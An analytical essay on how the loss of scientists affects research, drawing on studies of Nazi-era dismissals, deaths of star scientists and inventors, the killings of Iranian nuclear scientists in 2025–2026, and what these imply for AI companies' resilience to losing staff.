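The size of a workforce is only a rough guide to how well it would cope with losing people. Better evidence comes from natural experiments, events outside researchers' control that affect some groups and not others. Ordinary resignations are harder to learn from because people often leave a department that is already in trouble. A sudden death or a political purge usually has nothing to do with how well the research was going, so any decline that follows probably results from the loss.

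### German universities after 1933

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law that drove Jewish academics and political opponents out of German universities. Some science departments lost more than half their staff, while others lost nobody. About a decade later, Allied bombing wrecked some departments' buildings and spared others. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) uses the two events to compare the effects of losing people and losing buildings.

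When a department lost 10 per cent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations relative to less affected departments. If output followed a bell curve, that would move an average department from the 50th percentile of departments to the 42nd. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings lowered a department's output by only 0.05 standard deviations, a move to the 48th percentile. The bombed departments recovered after the war, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980.

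Waldinger's earlier paper, *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), tested whether the scientists who stayed also published less. Clarivate, the company behind the publication data, reports that Waldinger expected a decline among established scholars but could not detect one.

The two results are compatible. Suppose a department of 20 physicists loses two. If the other 18 publish as much as before, the department's output falls by a tenth, or by more if the two were unusually productive, and stays down until it hires people who are just as good. The departments' main problem was therefore finding replacements, rather than harm to the work of those who remained. Waldinger found that losing star scientists did the most damage, because stars attract other successful scientists.

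German departments had to find those replacements while the regime excluded many of the best candidates, and then through the war and the division of the country. These conditions affected every department, but they did the most harm to those with the most posts to fill, which may be why the gap lasted so long. An employer that can hire freely should recover faster.

Doctoral students fared worse than established scholars. In another study that Clarivate describes, Waldinger found that students in departments that lost staff were less likely to publish their dissertations in a top journal and had worse job prospects. One would expect this if much of a scientist's skill is tacit knowledge, because students still needed someone to learn it from, while established scholars already had it.

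### When a leading scientist or inventor dies

Many dismissed scientists carried on working in another country, so deaths are a closer match for know-how that disappears altogether. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied what happened to the collaborators of 112 academic "superstars" in the life sciences who died early and unexpectedly. It compared them with the collaborators of similar scientists who were still alive, because a researcher's output changes with age whether or not a colleague dies.

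The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The effect depended more on whether a collaborator and the scientist worked on similar ideas than on whether they had worked in the same place. This may help to explain why Waldinger found no effect on colleagues in the same department, who often work on different problems.

A field can do well after losing a leading scientist. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin compared the narrow fields in which 452 eminent life scientists were active when they died with similar fields whose leading scientists had lived. The dead scientists' collaborators published less in the affected fields, but articles by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent on average. Within five years, the newcomers' extra work made up for the collaborators' decline.

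Many of the newcomers had not worked in the field before, and their articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars tend to hold on to their leading positions "a bit too long". Outsiders may avoid a field while its most powerful figure controls the funding or dislikes their approach. But the recovery was not automatic, because outsiders moved in only where the remaining scientists were reasonably open to ideas from outside the field.

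Inventors resemble an AI company's staff more closely than professors do, because many of them work in teams at private firms. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) linked US tax records to patents from 1996 to 2012. They compared inventors whose co-inventor had died young with inventors whose co-inventor was similar but had lived. Eight years after the death, those who had lost a co-inventor earned 4 per cent less and had 15 per cent fewer patents, weighted by citations, than the comparison group.

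The effect was concentrated in close-knit teams, and disruption to the employer did not explain most of it. The survivors seem to have lost something specific to that partnership, such as knowing how the other person thought and which problems to hand over, and a replacement with the same qualifications would not restore it.

| Who was lost | Whose output | Compared with | Change | Duration | Source |
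|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists at German universities, after 1933 | Their departments | Less affected departments | Down 0.2 standard deviations for each 10% lost | Still visible in 1980 | Waldinger |
| Scientists at German universities, after 1933 | Established colleagues who stayed | Colleagues in less affected departments | No visible change | Not applicable | Clarivate |
| 112 leading life scientists | Collaborators | Collaborators of similar living scientists | Down 5 to 8% | Lasting | Azoulay and colleagues, *Superstar Extinction* |
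| 452 leading life scientists | Non-collaborators in the same narrow field | Similar fields whose stars had lived | Up 8.6% | Offset the collaborators' decline within five years | Azoulay and colleagues, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* |
| US inventors who died young | Co-inventors' patents | Co-inventors of similar living inventors | Down 15% | Measured after eight years | Jaravel, Petkova and Bell |

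### Co-workers, fields and programmes

The loss of one scientist can affect co-workers' output, the field's output and the survival of a research programme in different, even opposite, ways. When a leading biologist dies, collaborators may publish less for the rest of their careers while the field as a whole publishes as much as before. The biologist's own project may still end if the outsiders who enter the field have other interests.

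A programme with a fixed goal, such as building one working bomb, doesn't need to stay as productive as it was, as long as it can still do every necessary job. It might lose a third of its output and still succeed a year or two late, but it might fail after losing 2 per cent of its staff if they had a skill that nobody else could learn in time. An average fall of 5 or 15 per cent in papers or patents therefore can't show whether such a programme would survive.

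None of these studies measured whether a research programme survived the loss of its scientists. The lost scientists' colleagues were working on many separate projects, and the researchers counted publications and patents rather than whether any project reached its goal. The closest evidence on survival comes from programmes that an adversary tried to stop by removing their scientists.

### How many scientists Iran has lost

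States began targeting nuclear scientists during the Second World War, when Allied and Soviet forces raced to capture German scientists. *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, a Georgia Tech article by two political scientists, counts nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. The cases involve nine national nuclear programmes.

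Iran's nuclear programme provides the fullest modern record. Iran says it is peaceful. US intelligence agencies and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, believe Iran had a project to develop a warhead until 2003. Israel and some experts think Iran secretly continued important parts of that project.

Ten scientists involved in the programme died in attacks between 2007 and early 2025, according to Georgia Tech's article. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* gives a figure of six, most of them killed between 2010 and 2012 or in 2020. The higher figure may include people with looser ties to the programme.

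More scientists were killed in 12 days in June 2025 than in the previous 18 years. Israel's ambassador to France said Israel had killed at least 14, according to an Associated Press story in Arab News, *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025). The institute later identified 19 people, 11 of them on a list that the Israeli military had published. All 11 had ties to SPND, the Iranian defence organisation that Western governments link to weapons research.

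The institute found no public evidence of such ties for the other eight. One of them was married to a scientist on the Israeli list, and another was an AI specialist who may have been a bystander. As few as 11 weapons specialists may therefore have died that month.

The toll since the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026 is less clear. A CNN report carried by KQ2 says that SPND's head died in the first strikes. PressTV's *National Elites Day* (2026), an Iranian state media tribute, honours scientists and academics who died in the two wars. It also covers contributions to education and AI, not only nuclear technology, so it is not a count of nuclear scientists.

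Iran's specialist workforce is much larger than any of these figures. Georgia Tech's article says thousands more scientists may be working inside the country. If there were 2,000, 19 deaths would be about 1 per cent. After the June war, an Iranian official claimed that "hundreds of nuclear scientists" could replace the dead. In a group of 300, 11 deaths would be nearly 4 per cent.

Neither percentage is a good measure of critical expertise, because most nuclear scientists have never worked on a weapon. Nine of the 11 people on the Israeli list had taken part in the Amad Plan, Iran's early warhead project. The share of Amad's experienced staff who have died would be the most useful figure, but there is no reliable public count of how many remain.

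### How far the programme fell behind

Before June 2025, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could probably make enough bomb-grade uranium and build a weapon in three to six months. After that month's attacks, they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year. The estimate was unchanged after two months of renewed war, according to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

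Two American arms control experts independently reached a similar figure, estimating that Iran had suffered serious losses but could still build a weapon in a year, according to CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission put the delay at "many years", and the director of the CIA reportedly agreed.

Much of the disagreement may arise because the estimates are of different things. Making one crude bomb in a hurry, from uranium that Iran already has, could take a year if everything went well. Rebuilding the factories and laboratories needed to produce reliable weapons would take much longer. Governments also have reasons to skew their estimates, since a country that has just gone to war to stop a nuclear programme will want to report a long delay.

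Four days after the Reuters story, *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) gave a quite different account of the same damage. It described an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security, which found that the attacks were a major setback because they had destroyed important facilities and killed people central to the weapons work. By August, officials and nuclear experts were saying that the strikes had significantly slowed the programme but not eliminated it, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

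Inspectors cannot settle the matter, because Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites since June 2025. The IAEA puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade, at 440.9 kilograms. If enriched further, that could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had been unable to verify it for 17 months. They also don't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant near Isfahan, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

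Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the US president was threatening further attacks. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. The attacks have left outsiders less able to measure Iran's ability to build a bomb, whatever effect they had on it.

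### Did Iran lose experience it could not replace?

The case that it did starts with the seniority and expertise of the dead. The 11 scientists on the Israeli list had an average age of 60, and at least six had been senior managers at SPND. Their specialities ranged from explosives to computer simulation. The Institute for Science and International Security argues that in such a secretive programme, only a few people would have known how all the parts fitted together. Papers that might have helped their successors may also be gone, since Israel destroyed a copy of the programme's archive.

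The scientists' age strengthens this argument. Someone who was 60 in 2025 was in their late thirties when the main warhead project ended in 2003 or early 2004. Younger scientists may have learned the theory since then, but they would not have worked on a project of that size. American weapons laboratories had a similar worry about their ageing designers after the United States stopped designing new warheads.

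The same fact also limits the long-run effect of the deaths. Most of these scientists would have retired within ten years, and Iran would have had to pass on their knowledge or lose it anyway, but the attacks took away the time it had left to pass that knowledge on.

Supporters of the killings also expect them to frighten away recruits. Israel's ambassador predicted that anyone asked to join a future weapons programme would "think twice about it". During the June war, Israel used social media to threaten a much larger group of scientists, and offered rewards to informants. If this worked, the programme could lose many more people than were killed. But neither quietly turning down a job nor accepting one out of anger leaves a public record, so nobody outside Iran can tell which reaction was more common.

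The opposing view is that the knowledge had already spread. Ten of the 11 scientists held university posts, and two of them had supervised dozens of theses. When Amad's leaders scaled the project down in 2003, they planned to record past work, keep their staff and move some of the research into universities, where it would look ordinary. A programme that had prepared for 20 years to restart should depend less on its founders than one in which only the founders had the knowledge.

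Mark Fitzpatrick, a former US diplomat who specialised in non-proliferation, told the Associated Press that Iran had substitutes "in maybe the next league down" who would eventually finish the job. Another analyst, Pavel Podvig, thought uranium was the main obstacle and the rest was "reasonably well-known". This agrees with Livermore's experiment in the 1960s, in which three new physicists produced a credible design from public information, though only on paper.

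Iranian officials differed on how much the losses mattered. The president of Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran, where five of the dead had taught, said the deaths had left a gap that others could fill, but that this would take time. His account is more believable than the claim that hundreds of replacements were ready, partly because it was less convenient for Iran to admit.

The earlier deaths support the same view. Even the institute, which thinks the losses of June 2025 were much harder to overcome, describes earlier ones as disruptive at first but manageable in the long term. By the June war, Iran had built up its large stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. A French analyst told the Associated Press that the killing in 2020 had delayed the programme but not ended it. Israel's ambassador drew the opposite lesson, saying Iran would have had a bomb long ago without its repeated setbacks.

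Killing scientists may also make a government more determined to build a bomb. Georgia Tech's article warns that the dead can become martyrs, which strengthens support for the government and its nuclear work. PressTV's tribute shows that Iran honours them in this way, but not that more young Iranians want to do nuclear research as a result, or that the government has decided to build a weapon. After two wars, Iran would have had strong reasons to want one even if no scientist had died.

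The two sides disagree mainly about how long the harm from the deaths would last. An experienced team is hard to replace within a year, but a country with thousands of nuclear scientists can probably replace it within ten. How long it takes within that range depends on how much the older scientists had taught their students and how many people were willing to take their places, and there is no public information on either.

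### Why the effect of the deaths cannot be isolated

The effect of the scientists' deaths on Iran's nuclear programme is hard to separate from that of its other losses, because the country has only one such programme and it lost scientists, enrichment plants and records in the same 12 days in June 2025. Ideally, a researcher would compare similar programmes that lost only scientists, only buildings, both or neither. Waldinger could make a comparison close to this because there were many German departments and the bombing came years after the dismissals.

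The 2026 war made the effect of losing scientists harder to isolate. PressTV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026) reports the Iranian science ministry's claim that attacks damaged 44 scientific and higher education centres and caused losses of about $1.9 billion. The Iranian government has an interest in a high figure, but even much less damage would make it harder for the surviving scientists to work or train students. A drop in Iranian nuclear research after 2025 could therefore result from the loss of scientists, the loss of laboratories or the war in general.

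It also matters that some work can go on in parallel. In a simple model, the time needed to build a bomb is:

T = max(M, W)

If Iran produces bomb-grade uranium while it develops the rest of the weapon, the total time is set by whichever task takes longer. Suppose that damage to the enrichment plants raises the time for the uranium to nine months, and that the scientists' deaths raise the time for the rest of the weapon from four months to eight. The total is nine months with or without the deaths. The deaths would lengthen it only once Iran had repaired its plants enough to produce the uranium in less than eight months.

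This may be one reason the American estimate didn't change in 2026, although more scientists had died. The analysts Reuters interviewed gave other reasons: the United States had mostly attacked conventional military targets, and Iran still had its uranium, probably in tunnels too deep to bomb. Reuters noted that the deaths might have set Iran back further than the official estimates suggest. The head of the Institute for Science and International Security, a former nuclear inspector, said the deaths had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended.

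The earlier killings involved fewer people and came without large air strikes, but their effect is also hard to isolate. Iran also faced sanctions, sabotage and an agreement that limited its enrichment for several years. And if the main warhead project had stopped in 2003, as US intelligence believes, there was no full-scale weapons effort for the killings to slow. The growth of the uranium stockpile shows that enrichment continued, but it is weak evidence about whether Iran lost skill in weapons design.

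The evidence is therefore too weak to estimate how long the deaths delayed the programme. The programme has kept its capacity so far, so losing its senior scientists did not end it, but Iran's next attempt at a weapon could still take years longer because of their deaths.

### The legal and moral objections

International humanitarian law bans the deliberate killing of civilians. Legal scholars told the Associated Press that the ban might not protect nuclear scientists who belonged to the armed forces or took a direct part in hostilities. One American political scientist considered the Iranian scientists legitimate targets because they were helping a hostile government build weapons. Laurie Blank, a specialist in humanitarian law, thought it was too early to judge because outsiders didn't know what each scientist had been doing.

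Israel's ambassador said that Israel had killed people only for turning uranium into a warhead, not for studying physics. The distinction is hard for outsiders to apply. In June 2025 the IAEA's head said the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Many of the scientists' relatives also died in the attacks.

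Podvig asked where such a policy would stop, and whether physics students would be next. In an older appeal summarised by Stanford FSI, the Stanford scholars Hecker and Milani called for an end to the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists. They point out that these scientists have also faced intimidation and prison from their own government, so some may have had little choice about their work.

The legal argument for treating weapons scientists as targets would not apply to the staff of AI companies. Almost all of them are civilians who work on commercial products and take no part in hostilities.

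### What carries over to AI companies

The studies of collaborators probably apply to AI companies, at least when one person dies or retires. If someone with 20 close collaborators dies and each collaborator becomes 5 to 15 per cent less productive, the 20 together lose the output of one to three people. Adding the dead colleague's own work brings the company's loss to the output of perhaps two to four people. That would hurt a small team badly, but in a company with 2,000 researchers and engineers it is 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the total.

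Multiplying the sum would not give a reliable estimate of the effect of a large loss, because the studies looked at people who lost one collaborator and could turn to others. If many colleagues go at once, those who remain have fewer people to turn to, and the company has fewer experienced staff to train replacements. Among these natural experiments, only the German dismissals removed whole groups together, and the affected departments took decades to catch up.

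AI companies should find it easier to replace people than those departments did, as long as they can hire from rivals and from abroad. If a disaster struck the whole field, or governments stopped researchers from moving, the companies would compete for the same few candidates, as German universities did.

Waldinger's comparison of people with buildings is a poor guide to AI, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, whereas a mathematician in the 1930s could work with a desk and a library. An AI company might therefore suffer more than a German university did from losing a tenth of its equipment, and it is unclear whether losing a tenth of its staff would still be worse.

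Newcomers would probably help AI recover, as they did in the life sciences, but fewer of them could start at the frontier. A biologist entering a new field may need only a modest grant, while AI's recovery would depend heavily on companies that already had the chips. Competition makes it more likely that several such companies would remain if any one of them lost researchers.

Unlike the commercial AI industry, Iran's programme has one employer, works in secret, faces sanctions and can't hire openly from abroad. If a programme like that can lose many of its most senior people and keep much of its capacity, an industry with several large developers in different countries should be harder to stop. The comparison is only suggestive, because a bomb programme can succeed with decades-old physics, while an AI developer has to keep improving its models to stay at the frontier.

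The effect of fear may be the part of the Iranian case that applies most to AI, and it is also the least understood. In the studies of collaborators, a death did not mean that the survivors were in danger too. Violence against AI researchers could drive others out of the field, or make some of them more determined to stay. It would also give governments and companies a reason to conceal who works on frontier models and where. That secrecy would undermine an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, because inspectors would need to find and interview researchers.
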